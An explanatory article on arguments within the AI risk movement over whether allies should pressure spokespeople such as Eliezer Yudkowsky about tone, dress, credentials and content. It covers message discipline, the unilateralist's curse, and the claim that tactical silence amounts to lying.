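# Objections to policing spokespeople within the AI risk movement

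## How AI risk acquired public spokespeople, and what policing them means

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Since 2023, people who take this possibility seriously have disagreed about who should explain it to the public and how. Much of the disagreement concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has warned about AI for more than two decades and who became the movement's most prominent voice over a few months in 2023. Some of his allies have asked for a calmer or better credentialed messenger, and a few have asked him to stop. Other allies think it is a mistake to make these requests, and their objections would apply to pressure on anyone who speaks about the risk in public.

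### The movement and its members

Members of the AI risk movement believe that companies are building systems they do not know how to control, and that a sufficiently capable one could end human life without anyone intending it. They worry mainly about superintelligence, a system that outperforms all of humanity at every kind of thinking. They agree on little else. Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99%, according to a 2023 profile in TIME, while the movement's best-known joint statement gives no probability.

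Academic researchers and engineers at AI companies make up part of the movement. Another part grew up around LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who use quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under another name, in 2000. Nate Soares now leads MIRI, which calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. PauseAI organises activists. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, combines research with advocacy, and policy groups try to persuade legislators.

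For most of its history, the AI risk movement hardly spoke to the public. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 overview in Transformer, describes years of private discussion between researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build the technology. As a result, the movement produced long essays and gained some influence, but had very little practice at talking to the public. Its street protests are still small. One outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, by Transformer's estimate.

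### February to May 2023

Yudkowsky's first plan was to work out how to build AI safely. After giving up on it, he turned to the option he had left, which was telling the public not to build AI. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and, as TIME reports, put humanity's chances of survival at 0%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky began on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, with an episode of 20 February 2023 called *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). He told the two hosts that ChatGPT itself did not worry him, but that a later, far more capable system would almost certainly kill everyone. The hosts could not continue with the agenda they had prepared. They opened the episode with a recorded warning, in which one of them compared the conversation to hearing a terminal diagnosis from an honest doctor. Yudkowsky told TIME that he had expected to be "a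 tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he made more appearances.

The next month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported the first signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, as Mila, the institute he founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

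Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. The same month, TIME published his own article under a headline that began "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough". He called for a total halt and for international agreements under which governments would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some readers took this as an invitation to violence, and others as ordinary treaty enforcement. The article came up at a White House press briefing. A day after the article appeared, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had no cunning political purpose in writing it. He said he had assumed that a halt had no popular support, but friends had told him that people outside the technology industry might be open to one, and it seemed foolish not even to try saying what ought to happen.

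Yudkowsky then appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The 30 March episode, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (2023), ran for 202 minutes, 52 of them on how AI might kill people, according to the podcast's published outline. He also went on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, and gave a TED talk.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, in The New York Times, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) in places lists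 credentials, mentioning signatories who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as the two most cited computer scientists.

The organisers gave their reasons on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, which hosts the sentence. They wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the worst risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns, so that each worried person would know about the others. In the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they added that they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of views a person can state in public without others dismissing them as extreme.

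By the summer, the public had heard the fear from a man who had attended neither high school nor college and who talked for more than three hours, and had read the same fear in a 22-word sentence signed by some of the most decorated people in computer science.

### A spokesperson nobody chose

In this dispute, a spokesperson is anyone the public or the press takes to speak for the movement, appointed or not. Nobody appointed Yudkowsky, who gained the role by reaching an audience through podcasts and a magazine article. He does not seem to have claimed it either. In the comments under *Catching the Eye of Sauron*, a LessWrong post about how he and others were handling public attention, one reader reports him saying that he does not "represent his followers and their interests".

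Outsiders treat Yudkowsky as the movement's spokesperson regardless. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no single text that an opponent could answer, but does have a central figure, Yudkowsky. They were writing on behalf of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

The movement also has no body that could have chosen different spokespeople. MIRI can decide who speaks for MIRI, and PauseAI for PauseAI, but neither can decide for the other, let alone for a professor in Montreal. The movement's parts also want different things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement, but the protesters of March 2026, who share the fear it names, stood outside his company's office demanding a pause. Message discipline means agreeing in advance what to say, who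 says it and how, and then keeping to the agreement. A political party can replace a press officer who embarrasses it, but discipline is much harder for a movement in which nobody has the standing to agree on everyone's behalf, so allies pressure one another instead.

### Four grades of pressure

Pressure on spokespeople can be gentle, as with private advice, or severe. In the comments on *Catching the Eye of Sauron*, one person offered to help anyone in the field think through strategy. He said his background was extremely relevant, and another reader credited him with a long record of drawing large audiences on social media. A speaker can accept or decline that sort of help privately.

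Publicly criticizing a spokesperson's performance is a stronger form of policing. Another commenter in the same thread wrote that Yudkowsky's approach on the podcasts was so bad that it was doing much more harm than good, and that all the reactions he had heard from outside the community ranged from bad to irritated.

The next grade is a public call for a spokesperson to stop appearing. *Please be serious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Yudkowsky with a large contribution to the field and expresses hope that he will keep writing, but asks him to "please stop making public appearances". This grade sometimes overlaps with the one below it. The commenter who disliked the podcasts also wanted Yudkowsky either to step aside as the public face of the field or to get much better at the job quickly.

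The most severe form of policing is dismissal or disavowal by an organisation. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he spoke of burning down AI laboratories. An organisation can also disavow someone it never employed. In April 2026 police arrested a young man over a petrol-bomb attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence.

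Speakers have much more to lose further along this scale, from almost nothing at one end to a salary at the other, and fewer people can apply the pressure. Anyone with a forum account can criticise a podcast, but only an employer can dismiss a speaker, and Yudkowsky's employer is an institute he founded.

So an objection may hold against one grade of policing and fail against another. The complaint that allies air their quarrels where opponents can read them doesn't apply to private advice. The complaint that interviews go unfilled applies to a call to withdraw but hardly to a bad review, since a speaker who gets a bad review may well accept the next invitation. And someone who would shrug off a rude comment might still go quiet after watching a colleague lose a job.

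### Content, tone, dress and credentials

It also matters what the pressure is about. Some of it concerns content, meaning what a speaker claims or demands. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* read the article as asking governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter thought it was high time the community took seriously its own warnings against doing crazy-sounding things based on a quick calculation.

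Tone is how the speaker says something, for example with despair, impatience or heat. The commenter who wanted Yudkowsky to improve or step aside could not imagine where he would find the emotional energy, given his despair.

Participants argued at length about a fedora Yudkowsky had appeared in, though some called dress and manner trivial. Part of the internet associates fedoras with resentful misogynists. One reader of *Catching the Eye of Sauron* said that a man trying to save the world could swallow his pride and leave the hat at home. Another replied that nobody should ask people to be less than themselves, and that the request seemed fake. According to a third comment, Yudkowsky said that he wore the hat because he liked how it looked and that he was open to suggestions for a different one.

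Spokespeople face pressure over their credentials, the degrees, posts and publications that entitle a person to a hearing. TIME's profile of Yudkowsky mentions his lack of schooling in its second paragraph. Readers of the podcast discussion asked instead for a full written argument, open to peer review, that they could cite and criticise. There is also pressure to use spokespeople without expert credentials. Sherman, who jokes that editing video is about as technical as he gets, told Transformer that the movement needs an army of "regular people" speaking in their own communities. In the same article, the commentator Anton Leicht counts expert credibility among the movement's strongest assets and fears that a clumsy popular campaign would damage it.

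A request about dress doesn't involve a speaker's beliefs, but a request to stop saying 99% does if the speaker believes that figure. Real cases, such as Sherman's, are often harder to classify. He later said he regretted his wording but kept the claim, which he said was only that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down once it learned of the danger. The Center for AI Safety had objected to the "connotation" of such statements, which could mean either the wording or the claim.

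### A loaded word, and four objections

Objectors use "policing" to mean pressure from allies over who may speak and how, ranging from public criticism to calls to withdraw and dismissal. It does not include raising a concern privately. The term is loaded because it suggests an authority with enforcement powers, which the movement lacks, and makes critics sound like officers looking for an offence. Those who apply the pressure usually call it "feedback", which is hardly neutral either, because reasonable people are supposed to welcome feedback.

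The objectors make four complaints. First, pressure over tone has a chilling effect, because people who expect a penalty soften their views or keep quiet about them. Second, when a speaker withdraws, nobody else takes up the interviews. Third, demands for conventional manners and credentials amount to respectability politics, which means asking members of a group to adopt the manners of those in power so that the group will get a hearing. Such demands, they say, reward people for seeming sound, whether or not they are right. Fourth, allies who criticise one another in public give their opponents material.

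## The case for message discipline

The people who want the AI risk movement to choose its messengers more carefully mostly share its fears. Many think Yudkowsky is right, or nearly right, about the danger, which is why they mind so much how he explains it. Most of their case against his public appearances is in two LessWrong posts, one from April 2023, soon after his first round of podcasts, and the other from May 2026.

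### From "memetic warfare" to a request to stop

*Catching the Eye of Sauron* compares mass public attention to the enemy's searching gaze in *The Lord of the Rings*, which endangers anyone it settles on. The author argues that someone who writes in TIME, goes on hugely popular podcasts and comes up at a White House briefing is no longer talking to a select group of readers and should act accordingly. The author calls this new activity "memetic warfare", a contest over which ideas spread, and thinks MIRI had two sensible options, to stay out of public view entirely or to plan a campaign and run it well, but was drifting between them while Yudkowsky spent hours arguing with strangers on Twitter.

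The post calls for more outreach, and its author did not want Yudkowsky to talk less. It argues for a much simpler message, since the public only needs to know that serious people think AI might kill everyone. The author also wanted other people to help, because the future shouldn't depend on one man who had already done more than anyone could expect. A later addition to the post gives an example of how standing can help a speaker get a hearing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent AI risk sceptic, avoided conversations with people from LessWrong, which he compared to debating creationists, but he would talk to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

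In July 2023 the author added a note disowning "certain sections" of the post, without saying which, and maintaining that the central dilemma remained.

The commenter who wanted Yudkowsky to improve quickly or step aside objected that his approach polarises people. The commenter wrote that if the movement wins over half the experts but irritates the other half into hardening their opposition, policy will stall as it has on climate change. The commenter also said they greatly admired Yudkowsky's work and admitted that somebody had to do the interviews.

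Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had apparently prepared no notes, analogies or quotations from respected researchers for a three-hour conversation with Lex Fridman before an audience of millions. The reader gave the performance four out of ten. Someone who disagreed quoted the top Reddit comments on the episode, which were friendlier than those on Fridman's interview with Sam Altman, and added that Yudkowsky comes across as transparently genuine. Neither side had good evidence, because the critics were reporting what their acquaintances thought and the defender was relying on comments from people who had chosen to discuss the podcast.

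*Please be serious* goes much further and asks Yudkowsky to stop his public appearances. He had accepted an offer of $10,000 to debate an anonymous "AI lab director" on Liron Shapira's podcast, *Doom Debates!*, and the debate had taken place by 8 May 2026. The opponent interrupted, yelled and swore. The author grants that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison, but thinks the opponent made one good point, that Yudkowsky should perhaps never have agreed to the debate. When questioned in the comments, the author softened the request a little, saying that Yudkowsky should stop his appearances "or at least take them more seriously".

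### A reputation that other people share

The author argues that public figures usually choose more carefully whom to appear with as they become better known and more respected, partly because they are busy and partly because they have a reputation to protect. Taking part in a farce therefore does some harm even if it goes fairly well. In Yudkowsky's case, the author says, some of that harm falls on other people, because many viewers will judge the whole AI safety movement by him. A researcher who has never met him and had no say in his appearance may find it harder to get a hearing from a legislator who has seen the video. The author does allow that Yudkowsky might put his fee to a use that outweighs the damage.

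People were making this argument long before the public had heard of AI risk. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) raised concerns about MIRI's public image, and some readers at the time reported that acquaintances who thought Yudkowsky ridiculous thought the same of his subject. In February 2014 the author added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. The author wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and that they no longer applied to MIRI.

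Yudkowsky has said that he might change his ways if doing so ever looked like "the difference between death and life", though he thought it more likely that he would withdraw. *Please be serious* takes this to mean that he thinks humanity is probably doomed and his reputation is therefore unimportant, and calls the attitude self-defeating for anyone who thinks there is still a lot to be done. Part of the quarrel over manner may come from a disagreement about the odds of survival. But the value of a better reputation depends on how much it would raise those odds, and someone who puts them at 1% could still care a great deal about getting them to 2%.

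Commenters on LessWrong mostly disputed how much harm was done. One said that Yudkowsky is a charismatic and experienced speaker, and that founding a large AI non-profit and writing a well-known book are much rarer achievements than a college degree. The commenter added that anyone who competently explains a cause to newcomers helps it. Another pointed out that the debate had only 17,000 views on YouTube. The author answered that the video stays available to anyone who wants to portray Yudkowsky as an unqualified grifter, and cited a Reddit poll in which most respondents said not to take him seriously.

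In other replies, commenters questioned how much a movement's spokespeople share a reputation. One noted that the free software movement had both conventionally respectable intellectuals and Richard Stallman, its eccentric founder, appearing in public at the same time. On this view, an eccentric speaker reaches eccentric people whom conventional speakers would miss, while conventional speakers keep their own audience. The author thought it made more sense to appeal to the general public.

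Another commenter applied the argument to its author, saying that AI-generated pictures in blog posts also make the movement look less serious. The author replied that blog posts don't reach a general audience and that nobody regards the author as a public face of AI safety. The reply is fair, and it limits the argument to a few prominent people.

Some readers who disliked *Please be serious* agreed with part of it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to its tone but thought Yudkowsky had been unprepared and at times defensive on Ezra Klein's podcast. On LessWrong, a reader who otherwise rejected the argument agreed that it was probably unwise to debate someone who stays anonymous.

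### First impressions and polarisation

Those who worry about polarisation fear that people will pick a side early and then stop listening. They think this would be harder to reverse than a damaged reputation, which can sometimes recover. The longest statement of this worry is *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an April 2023 LessWrong post, apparently by the commenter who wanted Yudkowsky to step aside.

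The author starts with climate change, where half of the public became more sceptical that humans were responsible even as the evidence accumulated and the experts converged. The author, who has done academic research on cognitive biases, suspects this happened because people find it rewarding to share the beliefs of those around them, and so notice arguments that support those beliefs and avoid ones that don't. Once a belief marks membership of a group, more evidence may do little to shift it. Beliefs about AI had not yet reached that point in 2023, since most people held no strong view and opinions did not follow party lines. The author wanted the movement to persuade people through honesty, humility and empathy before that changed.

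Overstated certainty is the mistake the author describes most vividly. Yudkowsky may be rational to say 99%, given his assumptions, but a busy listener will decide he is crazy rather than sit through an explanation of them. A speaker who sounds so sure also implies that anyone who disagrees must be an idiot, and people resent this even when they can't say why they're annoyed. A commenter on *AI scares and changing public beliefs* who made the same case wrote that friends outside the community tended to find Yudkowsky's attitude "insufferable", and concluded that the movement needed either different people or better skills.

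The author learned some of this from talking about AI risk with a close friend, a machine learning researcher who had worked at DeepMind. Their first conversation went almost as badly as expected. In a later one, the author listened and argued gently, and they found out where they differed. The friend thought dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came, and saw no point in worrying yet. The author thinks experts matter most because the public sensibly takes its cues from them.

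Climate change is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The author takes the figures from a 2013 paper on party polarisation and admits that the reasons for the shift are unclear. If Americans were following their parties, climate scientists could still have lost half their audience however humble they were. The example does show that a sound scientific case can become partisan. In a comment on *My main predictions on how the AI debate will go*, written after the 2024 elections, the same author still worried that this would happen to AI.

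*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023) focuses on a much smaller audience, the people who run AI laboratories. Andrew Critch is a researcher who has worked at MIRI and helped to found several organisations concerned with existential risk. He gave humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years and had signed the pause letter early, but he thought that the movement's bad manners were making the problem worse.

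Critch's example is LeCun, whose views on AI he used to find thoughtful. He says numerous AI safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun, in public and in private, between roughly 2015 and 2020. He thinks LeCun's public statements about the risk have since become much worse, and he holds many of LeCun's opponents responsible. He regrets not objecting sooner and fears that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, will get the same treatment. This is Critch's impression of LeCun's state of mind, and LeCun could have reached his conclusions without anyone insulting him. Critch's account is also hard to reconcile with *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, which praises the movement for having made no enemies among machine learning researchers.

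Critch made a similar point about OpenAI. The company was easier to criticise than its rivals because it released products and published its opinions, and he feared that people joining in the criticism would teach every AI company to disclose less. He asked readers to "try to be nice to people you disagree with", including those who disagree about how to deal with existential risk.

Yet he did not want to police anyone. He thought May 2023 was a bad time for protests against AI, but added that the world works better if people don't feel shut down when someone like him says so. His request is about how members of the movement treat their opponents, and most of the objectors could accept it without changing their minds about who should go on television.

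### Weirdness points

Some advocates of discipline would let a speaker say something very strange if the speaker is ordinary in other respects. The usual name for this idea, "weirdness points", comes from Peter Wildeford's *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (2014), published under the name Peter Hurford. He wrote the post because he had heard the phrase many times but could find no post that explained it.

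Advocates of message discipline argue that listeners will put up with only so much strangeness from one person. Each unconventional opinion or habit uses up some of their patience, so the speaker should save it for whatever matters most. Wildeford gives the example of a vegan advocate who dresses as a punk rocker. He thinks it's unfair that people judge by appearances, but that the clothes still leave the advocate with less goodwill for making the case about animals. He applies the same reasoning to policy. A universal basic income might help the poor a great deal, but so would a better tax credit for low earners and looser zoning laws, which people don't find weird.

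The claim that a machine may kill everyone is so strange that people who warn about AI need all of their audience's tolerance for strangeness to make it, and have none left for eccentric clothing. *Book Review*, an essay on David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, extends the complaint to ordinary members of the community. According to the essay, some of them deride "normies" or use up their "weirdness points" so recklessly that a newcomer might suspect a cult.

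The weak part of the idea is the assumption that the budget is fixed. Wildeford called the evidence for it decent but "not great", and asked for a literature review and some market research. Readers have objected that the budget can grow, since people get used to an idea when they hear it often enough, and that it varies with the audience. A new and radical idea usually spreads first among a few receptive people, who may not mind oddity and may even look for it. That objection was stronger in 2014, when the movement was recruiting researchers, than it is for a speaker trying to reach Ohio voters.

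It is also hard to decide which weird things to give up. A hat is easy, but a demand for a worldwide halt is weird too. Someone who applies the advice about basic income to AI will replace the halt with a milder policy that sounds more normal. Wildeford recommends such substitutes when they are almost as good, but Yudkowsky objected to the pause letter because he thought a six-month pause was nowhere near as good as a halt.

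### Expert credibility, and whose message

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a clumsy popular campaign would damage the movement's expert credibility, which belongs to nobody in particular. Legislators can't check arguments about superintelligence themselves, so they look at who is making them, which is how the 2023 extinction statement worked. According to Transformer, he also thinks such a campaign could ruin the public's vague support for regulating AI.

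Leicht also fears that, to draw a crowd, organisers would have to take up popular causes such as stopping new data centres or protecting children online. He expects existential risk to get lost among them and drop out of whatever law eventually passes. He told Transformer that he had no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else, and that he thought people were just not very good at bridging it. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, called this attitude a kind of "anti-politics". McCoy said that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the groups that turn up will decide what the law contains.

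Some specialists in public communication also want a more disciplined message, but on a different subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in a story about extinction that connects with their own lives. As the title suggests, they want campaigners to talk about more concrete harms, which is close to what Leicht fears. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation. Transformer reports that the foundation's polling found existential risk last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

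Two people can both want message discipline and each think the other's message is the one that needs correcting. Nobody can settle that disagreement for the whole movement, so a call for discipline usually amounts to asking others to adopt the caller's strategy, though the caller may be right about the strategy.

### The unilateralist's curse

Unlike the arguments so far, the next one doesn't depend on facts about audiences. It comes from Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide readership, and two fellow philosophers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member, acting alone, can take a step that affects everybody. All the members mean well, and each will take the step only if it seems good for the group as a whole. Bostrom and his coauthors show that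 the group will still take harmful steps too often.

Suppose an interview with a hostile journalist would do the movement slight harm, which we can score as −1, and any of ten people could accept it. Each person's estimate of the score has an independent random error, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2. To think the interview worthwhile, a person has to overestimate its value by more than 1, or half a standard deviation. The chance of that is about 31%, so each person has a 69% chance of correctly declining. But the chance that all ten decline is 0.69 to the tenth power, or about 2.5%, so the interview goes ahead 97.5% of the time.

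In general, if *p* is the chance that one person makes the mistake and *N* is the number of people, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Nobody in the example is reckless, and the average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth. But the most optimistic of the ten determines whether the interview happens, and that person will, on average, sincerely estimate its value at about +2.

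Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this. Members can share their information and reasons before anyone acts. They can correct their own estimates by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. Or they can keep their opinions but defer to the group on whether to act, for example by majority vote or, if a vote is impractical, by guessing how one would go.

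The opposite danger arises when any member can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Suppose now that the interview would do some good, +1, but goes ahead only if all ten people approve. Each person has a 31% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so all ten approve only 2.5% of the time. The table gives the results for both interviews under four rules.

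| Who decides | Harmful interview (−1) goes ahead | Useful interview (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can accept | 97.5% | over 99.9% |
| One person decides for all | 31% | 69% |
| Majority vote (six of ten) | 5% | 83% |
| Anyone can veto | under 0.1% | 2.5% |

Voting on interviews is much better at stopping harmful ones than letting each speaker decide alone, and much better at allowing useful ones than giving every ally a veto. The movement doesn't hold votes, though. Individuals accept invitations, and allies complain afterwards. Speakers can read the criticism and carry on, but if they appear only when no ally objects, every ally has a veto, and useful statements will go unsaid even though each ally is acting in good faith.

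The model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, which makes it less useful for the quarrel over Yudkowsky, since that is largely about whether someone else would do the same interview better. It is more useful for decisions about content, such as whether anyone in the movement should call for airstrikes on data centres in a national magazine. The model also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Members of the AI risk movement read the same blogs and talk to the same friends, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten share the same error, the harmful interview goes ahead only 31% of the time, but a vote can't improve on that, because the voters all agree.

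Bostrom and colleagues raise the hardest objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. The authors suggest that we may remember the successful mavericks and forget the failures, and that outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg. They also concede that when other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, a rule of conformity makes matters worse.

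Before 2023, the AI risk movement had pressures toward restraint, and its members mostly kept out of public view. The unilateralist's curse justifies more restraint now only if the movement has since become too ready to speak, and we cannot tell from the model whether it has.

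## The objection that pressure over tone silences honest belief

Some members of the AI risk movement think the movement is still far too reluctant to speak out. They believe far more of their colleagues privately want AI development to stop than say so, and that each public complaint about a blunt speaker persuades a few more to keep quiet.

### How criticism of one speaker can silence others

Suppose Yudkowsky tells a podcast audience that AI will probably kill everyone, and an ally writes online that he came across terribly. Yudkowsky has had plenty of criticism and may well ignore it. But a junior policy researcher who holds much the same view also reads the comment and sees how colleagues talk about people who say such things. At her next meeting with a legislator's staff, she talks about AI-assisted bioterrorism instead of extinction. The staff come away thinking that only one eccentric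 podcast guest worries about extinction, so the next person who mentions it to them seems even stranger.

The ally in this example complained only about tone and might be delighted to hear the researcher talk about extinction calmly, but the researcher can't easily tell that from the complaint. Yudkowsky got into trouble for saying something alarming in an alarming way, so the safest lesson for her to draw is to avoid both the alarming claim and the alarming tone. The Center for AI Safety left onlookers with the same difficulty when it objected to the "connotation" of John Sherman's statements.

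The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes people weighing what a public statement would achieve, how it would affect their reputation, and how much they value speaking their mind. One person's statement rarely changes the outcome, so the choice is mostly between reputation and self-respect. Preference falsification also goes further than silence, because the researcher gives the staff a false idea of what she thinks when she talks about bioterrorism as if it were her main worry.

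Kuran used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989: many citizens disliked them but hid it from one another. His explanation draws on *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which shows how a tiny difference in people's caution can determine whether a whole group acts.

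Imagine ten people who all believe that AI development should stop. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must say so first. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, one for each person. The person with threshold 0 speaks regardless of what the others do. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are speaking.

Now suppose someone criticises the first speaker, and the second person becomes slightly more cautious, so their threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first person still speaks, but nobody else does, because nobody is willing to join a single speaker. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Anyone who judged opinion by counting public statements would conclude that one person in ten holds the belief, when all ten do. The table shows this case and two others.

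| What changes | Thresholds | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| The second person becomes slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The second person does so, but the last decides to speak regardless | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 0 | 10 |
| Only the last person changes, and becomes far more cautious | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 50 | 9 |

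If the last person decides to speak regardless, everyone else starts speaking again, which helps explain why people who worry about chilling effects put so much weight on individual courage. But if only the last person becomes more cautious, the group loses only one voice, however large the change. So the harshness of the criticism is a poor guide to how much silence it causes, which depends on who is frightened and how many others were waiting for them to speak.

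The model also assumes that all ten hold the belief, which people in the movement dispute. If five of them think development should continue with better safeguards, their failure to call for a halt accurately reflects their views.

The 2023 extinction statement partly addressed this problem. Hundreds of people signed at once, so nobody had to go first. But they could all sign only because it was mild and didn't call for a halt. So message discipline can make it safer to speak, but only about what the agreed message contains.

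### Tactical silence as lying

The angriest version of the objection came in October 2023, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* by Connor Leahy, who headed the AI safety company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour, who signed the post as Gabe. They had been discussing pauses and moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors, business contacts and politicians, and had heard the same reasoning from too many of them. These people said it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks) stopped, but that this wasn't feasible, so it was better to advocate something that was. They thought anyone who admitted to a more extreme belief would get less of a hearing for the feasible proposal, so one should be tactical about what one says while avoiding outright lies.

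Leahy and Gabe reply that this is lying. They say a person lies by hiding beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others, regardless of what the person intends or how it feels. If the aim is to gain influence, they call it "lying for personal gain".

Leahy and Gabe want people to state their belief that in a saner world all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that if it doesn't stop, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. They think many people in AI safety agree, but they had seen very few call for a stop consistently and in public. They name Yudkowsky and Soares as the clearest examples of people who did. Others were praising responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its systems become more capable. According to Leahy and Gabe, many of these people were much louder about the policies than about their private view that everything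 should stop. As a result, outsiders kept telling Leahy and Gabe that most of the community disagreed with them.

Leahy and Gabe reply "YOU ARE the Overton window" to people who speak tactically and treat the window as a fact they must adapt to. If Leahy and Gabe are right about what their colleagues believe, a halt sounds extreme partly because people who would welcome one don't mention it, and their silence makes it harder for anyone else to do so. Kuran's theory would lead us to expect this.

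Leahy and Gabe admit that honesty doesn't look obviously good to the person choosing it, because a candid person makes opponents, loses influence, and may seem less able to help. They still think people should be honest, even when honesty seems to increase the chance of doom, partly for moral reasons. They regard not lying in public about grave matters as a very strong default rule, and they don't think that personal influence, even with a promise to use it well, justifies an exception.

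They also think that people who calculate the benefits of silence leave out some of its harms. A lie can hurt potential allies the liar knows nothing about, and it makes lying more acceptable to everyone around the liar. The damage is greatest when the silent person is a leader, a funder or one of an organisation's first ten employees, because people with less status copy those with more.

So their plan would start with a joint press release stating the belief in plain words, issued by Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, and the Alignment Research Center, founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Safety staff at AI companies, and company leaders who agreed, would repeat the message. Everyone could then work together openly against the organisations that were still racing. In Granovetter's example every speaker counts as one person, but a statement from a major funder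 might meet many people's thresholds at once.

Leahy and Gabe don't say how many people confided in them, and Christiano is the only person they accuse of silence by name. They also say that readers who press an acquaintance to speak out will often find someone caught up in politics, but "not that rarely" someone who actually wants to keep racing. This weakens their case, because people who want to keep racing aren't hiding a wish to stop.

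### Whether it is a lie to advocate the second-best policy

A commenter whom others address as Daniel wrote the most upvoted reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the post's argument depended on its definition of "lie". People don't generally use the word for keeping a belief to oneself, he wrote, and "mislead" would have been fairer. He also argued that campaigning for one's second choice isn't dishonest. Someone might want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Similarly, a person could think that a perfect society would pause AI development, but that responsible scaling policies are the best thing to advocate in ours.

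Daniel says the campaigner in the wage example is honest "unless they're being dishonest about their preference for $20/hr in other communications". Leahy and Gabe are complaining about people who do conceal their first choice, because they expect to lose credibility if they reveal it. The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "lying" suggests. Whether arguing for a compromise is misleading depends on what listeners will conclude from it. Few legislators who hear a case for $15 will infer that the campaigner thinks $20 would be too high. But if they hear someone describe a policy as the pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing, they may well infer that the speaker thinks a moratorium goes too far. A speaker can prevent this by adding one sentence about what they would prefer.

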